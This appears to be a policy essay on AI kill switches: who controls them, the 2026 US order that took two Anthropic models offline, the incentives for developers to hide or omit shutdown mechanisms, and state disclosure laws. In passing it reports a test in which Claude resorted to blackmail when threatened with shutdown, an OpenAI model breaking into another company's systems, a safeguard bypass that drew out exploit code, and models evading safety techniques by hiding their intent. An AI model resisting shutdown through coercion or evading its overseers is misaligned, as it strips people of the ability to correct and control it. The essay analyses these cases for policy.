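Publicizing a plan looks more promising when people can act on it. *Chemical Manufacturing and Refining Industry Legitimacy* (Heath and Lee, 2016) reports the fourth phase of a long-running study of one community near chemical plants and refineries. The industry there had made its operations safer and had used a cartoon character called Wally Wise Guy to teach residents to shelter indoors. Heath and Lee argue that safer operations can build trust, and that simple instructions can make residents more confident that they could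 respond to an emergency. Because the industry did both in the same place, the study can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the safety improvements.

AI developers have given the public nothing comparable to do. A hospital or bank that relies on an AI model could prepare to work without it, and its staff might find a developer's emergency plan more reassuring if the plan included instructions for doing so.

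Officials' power to refuse is the hardest condition to judge. At Shoreham it coincided with conflict, but officials used it because they already thought the plant was unsafe. When officials examine a plan and approve it, people may find the approval more reassuring because officials could have refused, but a company can get that benefit only by accepting some risk of refusal.

Three main cases that differ in at least four ways can't show which condition mattered most. The cases are also unrepresentative. People remember Shoreham because the plant never opened, and the Ford campaign because it gave the industry a slogan. The Kanawha companies volunteered, so they may have been unusually well prepared to face their neighbors. The choice of case also affects the conclusion, since the California meetings suggest that the public ignores emergency plans and Shoreham suggests that a plan can stop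 a project.

The 15,000 chemical filings could have provided a fairer test. Only plants that held more than a threshold amount of a substance had to publish a plan, so researchers could have surveyed the neighbors of plants just above and just below the threshold, before and after June 1999. They would have had to allow for companies that reduced their stocks to avoid filing, since those companies may have expected the worst reaction.

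## Does it matter who controls the switch?

A shutdown mechanism protects people from an AI system, but it also gives whoever controls it power over everyone who relies on that system. The same mechanism can therefore reassure one group and threaten another. In June 2026, many people outside the United States learned that the US government could cut off the AI models they used, even though a private company provided them.

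### Developers and customers

A developer can usually stop its own model faster than anyone else, and its staff know the model best. But it loses money whenever it stops a popular product, so people who doubt its motives will wonder whether it would act in time. In June, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic disputed the danger, but anyone can make the same accusation against a developer that keeps a product running after a warning.

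Customers who can stop their own AI agents will probably use them more, just as Dietvorst's forecasters used a model more when they could adjust it. But customer control does little to protect everyone else, because a customer can stop only its own agent, and a criminal using one to break into a bank won't want to stop it.

### How Washington took two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected cyberdefense partners. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'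 nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Sacks said this amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in tests, and that every model the company tried could write the same code.

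Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), which may have reassured Americans more than Canadians.

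The Commerce Department issued a legal order to turn off Fable, and Anthropic complied within hours. The department had no mechanism of its own for turning off the model. When a developer announces how quickly it can stop a model, it also tells people how quickly a government could make it do so.

### How foreign governments reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded, "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Four days after the order, French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on technology from Mistral, a French AI company. He said France could not "rely on the goodwill of certain partners", Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. They also quote Alexandra Geese, a German member of the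 European Parliament, who said the US viewed Europe "as an enemy, not as a friend and ally".

Some of this started before the order. The European Union had already launched a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and France is very unlikely to have prepared a new tool for its civil service in four days. The Canadian AI company Cohere reported "huge" interest from potential customers after the ban, but it had a commercial interest in saying so.

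Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that many Europeans misread the order when they called it a kill switch aimed at them. According to press reports he cites, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, including Americans. When Anthropic refused, export controls were the strongest legal tool available, and those apply to foreigners. Christakis thinks nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users, since the order covered a French cyberdefender but not an American criminal. He also points out that Europe has long argued for restricting AI models whose safeguards fail.

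This is a good argument about what Washington intended. It wouldn't reassure a hospital in Lyon that had lost a tool it relied on, and Christakis agrees that the dependence is real.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compares the order to the loss of trust after Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting US commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one program did "not apply to U.S. citizens", which alarmed people everywhere else. The government later declassified many documents, and technology companies published how many requests for data they received. Europe's highest court has nevertheless struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the US. If Kerry's comparison is right, openness after the event restores only part of the lost trust.

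### Who decides, what stops and on what grounds

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in October by the legal affairs site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) say that politicians who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and what would justify a shutdown. The June order had all three problems.

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Some people therefore suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. The government could have responded by publishing the order, its reasons and its legal basis, but it had not done so, according to Just Security's *Legal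 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

It was also unclear what the law allowed the government to shut off. Export controls apply most easily to a model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. Customers who use Fable over the internet don't receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would barely have affected them. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

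Anthropic warned that if a narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model, almost no frontier developer could release a new one. The think tank R Street asked whether the government now had a kill switch for every vulnerability, "regardless of who makes the claim". The claim in this case came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, but a future claim could come from a competitor.

In *AI is already too powerful*, Congressman Lieu (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same confusion. He argues that Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" because it had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His AI Kill Switch Act would name the official in charge and make shutdown a last resort. If the law sets out the grounds for a shutdown in advance, a company knows what to expect and a court can check whether officials followed the rules.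 Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

But defining the power in law may also expand it. Christakis found no clear existing law that would have let the government stop Americans from using an American model at home. A new law could fill that gap, and officials might use the power more often if they had a procedure ready than if they had to improvise. Lieu's case is therefore strongest if the law limits the power as carefully as it grants it. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such limits days before the order. Amodei wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" and a third party to assess the risk.

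### Fear of AI and fear of government

Turning off a general-purpose model stops harmful uses, but it also stops people from using the model to write, research and criticize the government. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, calls AI "an expressive tool" whose users keep their constitutional rights. He was criticizing laws on AI-generated content, but his point applies at least as well to an order to shut down a whole model. The danger is greatest if officials can act in secret against a company they dislike.

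FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (February 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans. Seventy-two percent were at least "somewhat" concerned about "the everyday use of AI", and the same percentage were at least somewhat concerned about "the government regulating human-made expression that uses AI". At least 44% must therefore have had both concerns. Slightly more respondents were "very" or "extremely" concerned about AI use (41%) than about regulation (35%).

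The survey had no question about shutdown powers. Its second question was about regulating what people express, so the results don't show that Americans fear government control of AI as much as AI itself. Someone could fear censorship and still want officials to be able to stop a model that was attacking the power grid. FIRE also campaigns on free speech, and "somewhat" concerned can mean only mild worry. Still, the poll suggests that people would more readily accept a government switch if the law kept it well away from speech.

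### Chips that a foreign power could turn off

China raised the same worry about hardware a year earlier. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chip (Fortune, 2025). In a notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American experts had said Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature.

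Nvidia denied having any such features, and in August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be "a gift to hackers" and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Its chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so an attacker who took over such a switch could do great damage. Nvidia compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It did not object to features like remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them.

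Nvidia also pointed to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and had the ability to unlock. Researchers found serious flaws in it. A CyberScoop opinion piece, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, makes the same comparison to argue against Lieu's bill.

Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. The US had lifted its block on H20 sales to China only two weeks before the summons. According to Geopolitechs, if the chip failed a formal security review, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies could no longer buy it. Nvidia's statement was therefore partly a message to customers. This financial interest doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it makes Nvidia an unreliable source on how much a kill switch would reduce trust.

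China's reaction isn't neutral evidence either, because its Ministry of State Security had suggested using Chinese chips in sensitive posts ten days before the summons. Still, the regulator acted when American chip tracking was only a proposal, so talking about a switch can create suspicion, or an excuse for it, before anyone builds one.

Supporters of chip controls argue that export rules are hard to enforce once a chip has left the country. The US government's *AI Action Plan*, which Geopolitechs quotes, argues that advanced chips could give adversaries new military capabilities, and recommends exploring ways to verify where the chips are. Location reporting would help inspectors find smuggled chips. It would not let anyone turn a chip off, although the Chinese regulator mentioned location tracking and remote shutdown together. Supporters may accept losing Chinese buyers' trust, since they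 want to keep the best chips out of China anyway, but losing the trust of buyers in Germany or Japan would be a real drawback.

### Why Britain turned down a switch

In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with the campaign group ControlAI on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order British data centers to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Sobel separately proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 8 September that the government had declined to back the ban but said it was exploring narrower national security measures. Six days later, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the government had also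 rejected calls for a kill switch.

The objection in Hale's headline is that the superintelligences would come from the US. A British minister could close data centers in Britain, but a dangerous American model could keep running elsewhere. The economy probably mattered too. In April, technology secretary Liz Kendall called pausing AI "a double betrayal" that would show Britain was closed to new ideas, according to The European's *Britain must shape AI future*. A kill switch is much less drastic than a pause, but it might still worry a company deciding where to build a data center.

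The objection about reach is weaker than it sounds. RAND's Michael Vermeer thought that local action could have been enough for the incidents so far, and a British switch would help if the dangerous system were running in Britain. But it would not prevent an American decision to cut Britain off. One critic quoted by IT Pro said that Britain's dependence already gives foreign powers "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. IT Pro also cited a survey by Proton, which sells alternatives to American services, in which 74% of respondents were worried about losing access to services.

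### Organizations that depend on one model

The June withdrawal probably did little damage to businesses. The models had been out for three days, and most companies had not yet built them into their products, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*. A shutdown after companies have done so could be much worse. Fable was unavailable for about 18 days, while a service that promises 99.9% availability can be down for less than nine hours a year. A government order could also forbid the supplier from warning its customers.

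Some organizations depend on a model without knowing it. A law firm, for example, might buy contract-review software from a company that uses Fable. The business research firm Forrester recommends asking suppliers which models they use and testing a replacement before it is needed. Gartner, a competitor, also advises organizations not to tie their most important work to one model or provider.

A second American supplier protects a customer against an order aimed at one company, but not against an order that covers the whole American industry. Forrester warns that buying from Europe or China instead carries a similar risk, because those governments can impose controls too. The safest backup is a model the customer has downloaded and runs on its own machines. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be attractive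 backups for some purposes.

Nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. A buyer in Paris may choose a downloaded model because no government can turn it off, and anyone worried about runaway AI will dislike it for the same reason. Each time a government uses its power over the models it can reach, it gives customers a reason to switch to downloaded ones.

### Who gains confidence and who loses it

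| Who controls the switch | Likely to be reassured | Likely to be worried | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | People who already trust the company | People who doubt its motives | Polls on trust, and experiments on other kinds of oversight |
| The customer | The customer | People whom the customer's AI could harm | Good experiments on use, weaker ones on trust |
| One's own government | People who fear AI companies more than officials | People who fear censorship or political favoritism | Polls on who should set standards, but none on who should control a switch |
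| A foreign government | Some of that country's own citizens | Governments and businesses elsewhere | Statements by politicians and companies after one withdrawal, and China's questions to Nvidia |

The most dramatic evidence is about foreign control, but almost all of it comes from people with something to gain. Carney and Lecornu already wanted more domestic technology, and Mistral and Cohere sell it. No published survey appears to have measured what the French or Canadian public thought of American AI before and after 12 June.

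Researchers could test the effect of control directly by describing one shutdown mechanism to people in several countries and changing only who may use it. They could also track what foreign customers buy. Leicht doubts that the US will lose its lead soon, because no other country comes close in building data centers or making chips. Foreign customers may therefore keep paying for American AI even if they trust it less.

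## Why might a developer leave out a safeguard or keep it quiet?

A developer that expects news of a safeguard to frighten people has a reason to install it secretly. If the developer can't keep the safeguard secret, it may do better without one, but only if the publicity would harm the developer more than the safeguard would help it.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shutdown mechanism costs a developer $2 million to build and saves it $3 million in expected accident losses. Publicizing the mechanism would cost another $4 million in lost trust, because people would conclude that the model is dangerous. Installing it quietly gains the developer $1 million (3 − 2), leaving it out gains nothing, and installing it openly loses $3 million (3 − 2 − 4), so the developer installs it quietly.

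Now suppose a law meant to inform the public requires developers to disclose any safeguards they have, but doesn't require them to have any. The developer can no longer build the mechanism and keep it quiet, so it does best to leave the mechanism out, even though the safeguard was worth building.

| Situation | Install quietly | Leave out | Install openly | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity costs 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 | Install quietly |
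| Publicity costs 4, and the law requires disclosure | Illegal | 0 | −3 | Leave out |
| Publicity raises trust by 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Install openly |
| Publicity costs 4, but silence costs 5 | −4 | −5 | −3 | Install openly |

The last two rows show two cases in which the result reverses. If publicity raises trust, the developer announces the mechanism without any law. If people punish silence heavily enough, it does so even though the announcement hurts. The penalty for silence has to exceed 4 without a disclosure law, because a silent developer can still have the mechanism and avoid the bad publicity. A penalty above 3 is enough with the law, because a silent developer then can't have the mechanism.

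The law leads a developer to omit the mechanism only if the loss from publicity exceeds 1, which is what the mechanism is worth to the developer after subtracting its cost. The experiments on phone radiation give little reason to expect a large loss. News of a precaution made people slightly more worried, but in the biggest studies it didn't change their trust in the authorities. An announcement may also reassure some people and alarm others, so the loss depends on how many react each way. But managers act on the reaction they expect. American chemical companies expected panic, then held public meetings that almost nobody attended. A developer that similarly overestimated public alarm about a shutdown mechanism could omit it needlessly.

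Even without a disclosure law, a hidden safeguard can be discovered. If late discovery brings the same loss of 4, installing a safeguard quietly becomes worse for the developer than leaving it out once the chance of discovery exceeds 25%.

The 3 in accident losses includes only the developer's own losses. If the mechanism would also save hospitals, banks and other bystanders 20, the developer's payoff from leaving it out would still be 0, but the public would be 20 worse off.

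### Why silence should give a company away

In theory, buyers should punish companies for staying silent even if no law requires disclosure. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies with good products will prove it, and that buyers will then assume the worst of those that say nothing. Economists call the result "unraveling" because companies give up their silence one at a time.

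In a hypothetical example, five developers have mechanisms that stop a runaway model in 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of tests. Customers know these five figures but not which developer each belongs to. Each developer can publish its result at no cost, but none can lie.

1. If everyone is silent, customers assume the average of 60% for each developer. The developers at 100% and 80% gain by publishing.
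2. Customers now assume that the three silent developers average 40%, so the one at 60% publishes.
3. The two that remain average 30%, so the one at 40% publishes.
4. Only the developer at 20% is still silent, and customers know exactly why.

Small changes to the assumptions can stop this process. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as a 15-percentage-point drop in customers' estimate would, perhaps because it has to pay for outside testing. The developer at 40% would end up with the equivalent of 25%, which is worse than the 30% customers assume if it keeps quiet. The two weakest developers then stay silent.

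Customers may also doubt that a silent company has anything to disclose. Suppose the example also included five developers that had never tested their mechanisms, and that these mechanisms were as good on average as the tested ones. The two weakest tested developers could then stay silent and pass for untested, and customers would assume about 51% for every silent developer. This also gives a developer that fears a bad result a reason not to run the test. Frontier developers are in a similar position. Everybody knows they can cut the power to their own machines, but outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has ever timed how long that takes.

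The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. If people saw a shutdown mechanism as a sign of danger, lacking one would be good news, and a developer might boast that its models were too safe to need one. Few companies are likely to try this, since most American voters favor an off switch.

### People are too generous to the silent

Even in a simple setting, many people don't draw the conclusion the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

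Senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. A fully skeptical receiver would have treated silence as the lowest number, but many receivers guessed too high. Senders had predicted these guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to their predictions. They hid bad numbers because they expected receivers to overestimate them. Receivers became skeptical enough only after repeated feedback on what silent senders had withheld.

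The public almost never gets such feedback about shutdown mechanisms. If a developer says nothing and no accident happens, nobody learns whether it had a good mechanism, a bad one or none. The players also knew that every sender had a number, while many people have never wondered how long a company takes to stop its model. On the other hand, most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, while the players had no reason to dislike the senders. But this general distrust isn't specific to the companies that have said least about shutdown.

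A commentary on the research, published on the economics website VoxEU, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For shutdown mechanisms, someone could publish a table of developers with a blank next to each one that had not reported a test.

### What makes candor expensive

A developer that talks about danger may seem to be advertising. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* that leading AI companies have hyped the danger to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful, for instance by comparing it to nuclear weapons. He thinks this has damaged trust in the field. One of his examples is a test in which Anthropic researchers worked hard to corner Claude, and it resorted to blackmail when they threatened to shut it down. Ng says that news reports left many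 people believing the model had done this naturally.

A company that announces a kill switch is open to the same accusation, since the announcement implies that its model is powerful enough to need one. But Ng doesn't show that hype caused the distrust. The surveys in the letter found that 49% of Americans reject the growing use of AI and 17% embrace it, while in China 10% reject it and 54% embrace it, but the two countries differ in much more than how their companies talk about AI. The accusation also became harder to sustain in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. It is strongest against vague warnings and weaker against specifics such as shutdown times and failure rates, which would have little advertising value.

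Critics also suspect developers of asking for rules that suit them. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) points out that Anthropic publicly opposed the California safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. Anthropic may have supported SB 53 out of self-interest or because it thought SB 53 was the better law. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so if a developer describes its own shutdown mechanism while lawmakers are debating whether to require one, some people will think it is lobbying for its own design.

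Politicians may retaliate too. Anthropic told investors in October that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company said this could include investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, but that it expected to keep speaking out.

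Candid reports can lead to new legal demands. In June, news of a way around Fable's safeguards led to the government order that took the model offline, and OpenAI's account of the July breakout gave the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act a powerful argument. A manager who remembers these cases may hesitate to publish a list of the ways a shutdown mechanism has failed. But a developer can't always keep an incident quiet, because a victim may disclose it first, as Hugging Face did in July.

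### Repairs, reports and lawsuits

American evidence law partly protects companies that improve safety after an accident. Under the federal rule (Justia, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*), a victim can't use a later repair to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission of fault.

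Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network in March, and its developer installs a faster shutdown mechanism in April. If the hospital sues, it can't use the April mechanism to prove that the developer was negligent in March. But if the developer argues that a faster shutdown wasn't feasible, the court may let the hospital use the mechanism to show that it was.

If an agent breaks into a second hospital in May, the rule doesn't keep evidence of the April mechanism out of that hospital's lawsuit. A 1997 committee note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) explains that the rule covers only changes made after the event that caused the harm. The hospital could argue that the mechanism shows the developer knew about the danger, and the developer could use the same evidence to show that it had taken care.

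The rule doesn't define which measures it covers, and courts have disagreed about it. A company that publishes a frank investigation along with a repair can't be sure that a court will exclude both from evidence, so its lawyers may advise it to fix the problem and write as little as possible about it. They would have a harder time defending a decision to install no safeguard, because a victim could point to competitors that had a working one.

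### The security argument for secrecy

Some details of a shutdown mechanism could help an attacker. Someone who knows which events trigger an alert can try to avoid them, and someone who knows which server authorizes a model to run can try to take over that server. The AI system itself may also learn from a published description. Anthropic has warned investors that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding what they are trying to do (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

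This is a good reason to withhold alert thresholds and network addresses, but not to hide that a mechanism exists, how quickly it works, how often it failed in tests or who ran the tests. Customers can learn a lot from a failure rate that would be of little use to an attacker. Secrecy also harms security, because outside engineers can't find flaws in a design they have never seen. Some published details don't help a model escape, either. For example, a model that learned its output stops whenever OpenAI's Control Room breaks down would have no obvious reason to disable the system.

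Companies can use security as an excuse. When a company says "we can't discuss that for security reasons," an outsider can't tell whether it is protecting a good mechanism or hiding a bad one. A developer with a good mechanism could let an independent tester examine it in confidence and publish only the result.

### What customers and insurers want to know

Business customers give developers a reason to talk about safety. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts these customers by emphasizing how safety-minded it is. A bank that connects an AI agent to its payment system will want to know how to stop the agent, and can demand an answer before signing a contract.

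But customers also dislike interruptions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared how the two companies introduced new models in September. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Anthropic advertised that its safeguards would intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% less often per session for some users doing cybersecurity work. Anthropic's advertising shows that a developer can compete by promising to interrupt customers less. That doesn't necessarily mean offering less protection, since fewer interventions may mean fewer false alarms.

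Customers run into this kind of safeguard, so a developer can't keep it quiet for long. A mechanism that stops research models inside the company is much easier to keep quiet, because customers don't see it.

Insurers could reward a developer for installing a mechanism even if the public never hears about it. A factory owner can show an insurer the sprinklers and pay a lower premium, and an AI developer could do the same with the results of a shutdown drill. In the numerical example, a discount would make quiet installation more attractive. Under a disclosure law, it could also lead the developer to install the mechanism rather than leave it out, but only if the discount were worth more than 3.

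Insurers may not have much influence over the worst accidents. Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. If nobody can insure the largest losses, premiums won't reflect them. The developer couldn't pay for them either, since a company can't lose more than it has. A developer weighing only its own losses therefore leaves out much of the damage in the cases where a shutdown mechanism would matter most.

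Developers also share a reputation. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry and Anthropic's own business, according to Ortutay. One developer's shutdown mechanism therefore also protects its competitors, who don't help pay for it. This gives each company a reason to spend too little on shutdown mechanisms and to want the others to spend more.

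### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its risks, and it can face lawsuits if the description is misleading. Anthropic published its filing for a first share sale on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section had about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that systems might take large-scale harmful actions without human intervention.

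Anthropic also conceded in its SEC filing that its safeguards against misuse and misbehavior were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). With the words "have been", the company acknowledged that this had already happened.

Commentators disagree about how candid this was. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" while it helped set the company apart, but that a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and wanted to sound as normal as possible.

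They are using different standards. The warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for Anthropic, whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

Legal liability rewards broad warnings, which is the prospectus's greater weakness for a reader who wants to know about shutdown. An investor who has read that safeguards may fail will find it hard to claim later that they weren't warned. But a company could give the same warning whether it had a well-tested shutdown mechanism or none at all. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

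The filing didn't scare investors away. By late November Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence against the fear that admitting to danger ruins a company's standing with investors, because they already knew Anthropic's views and were also buying a share of its rapidly growing revenue.

Investors don't seem to punish vagueness much either. After Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds in its safety framework with looser descriptions in October 2024, the rating organization SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic's value rose by more than $900 billion while it had the low score. Some investors may have minded, but evidently other things they liked about the company mattered more to them.

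### Has a developer left out a shutdown mechanism to protect its image?

The best-known incidents don't show a developer leaving out a safeguard. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, but the company had built one and reported the failure within days. Cruise concealed what its car had done after a crash, which is different from leaving out a safeguard. General Motors is a closer parallel. Critics believed it had pressed Ford in 1956 to stop advertising safety for fear of frightening buyers, but Ford went on selling the safety equipment.

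Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment doesn't show that the company was worried about looking dangerous. On 24 February 2026, in the same month that it raised $30 billion, the company removed from its safety framework a commitment to pause under certain conditions. It substituted nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, review by outside experts, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The commitment was a promise about business decisions, and removing it didn't take away any means of turning a model off. Anthropic also made the change in a published document. Some critics think the timing suggests commercial pressure.

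A developer that runs models on its own machines can always shut them down by cutting the power, but it could leave out the expensive parts of a shutdown system, such as an automatic stop, regular drills or an engineer on call at night. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer skipped these to protect its image or because it was short of time, wanted to save money or thought them unnecessary.

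The incentive shows only that a developer could gain from leaving out a safeguard. To establish that one did so for this reason, investigators would need evidence of the motive, such as an email in which managers rejected a mechanism because of how it would look, or testimony from the engineers who proposed it.

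## Can disclosure laws remove the reasons to omit safeguards?

A law that only requires developers to disclose their shutdown mechanisms can't remove the reasons to omit one. It could even add a reason, because a developer that fears the publicity can avoid it by having nothing to disclose. A law that requires every developer to have a mechanism takes away that option and also weakens the fear of publicity, since people can't infer much about one company's model from a switch that every company must have.

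The American laws passed so far mostly require disclosure. The best-known proposals of 2026 would require a shutdown or override mechanism, but they differ in how much the public would learn about it.

### California's disclosure law

California nearly required shutdown mechanisms in 2024, two years before kill switches became a national issue. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law Newsom signed a year later.

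That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and doesn't require a shutdown mechanism. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A company could describe an automatic stop and how fast it works, but it could probably also comply by describing a committee that would meet to consider a response.

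The company must then follow its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the company commits to stopping a suspicious training run within 30 minutes, taking two hours could be a violation. If it promises only an "appropriate response", the same delay probably isn't one. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to keep their published promises vague.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send that version to anyone.

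Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will produce a yearly report with anonymized totals, so Californians may learn how many incidents it reviewed but not which companies had them.

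The definition of an incident is also narrow. Suppose a model broke into another company's computers, hurt nobody and did modest damage. The developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to test whether the emergency response works. For each new model, a large developer must summarize how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, but it could report that they weren't involved. The attorney general can sue a company for making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects employees responsible for handling such risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who watched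 a shutdown drill fail may be the only person who could tell the state that the published account was wrong.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be obsolete, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that can guide later laws. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but verification is still the weaker part of the approach, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

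The legislature declared in SB 53 that "greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust". The law contains no evidence for this. In the vaccine experiments, specific disclosures raised trust, but in the largest phone radiation studies, news of precautions did not change it.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

Singer and colleagues say SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Unlike California, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, under SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes this requirement as a first for a US state.

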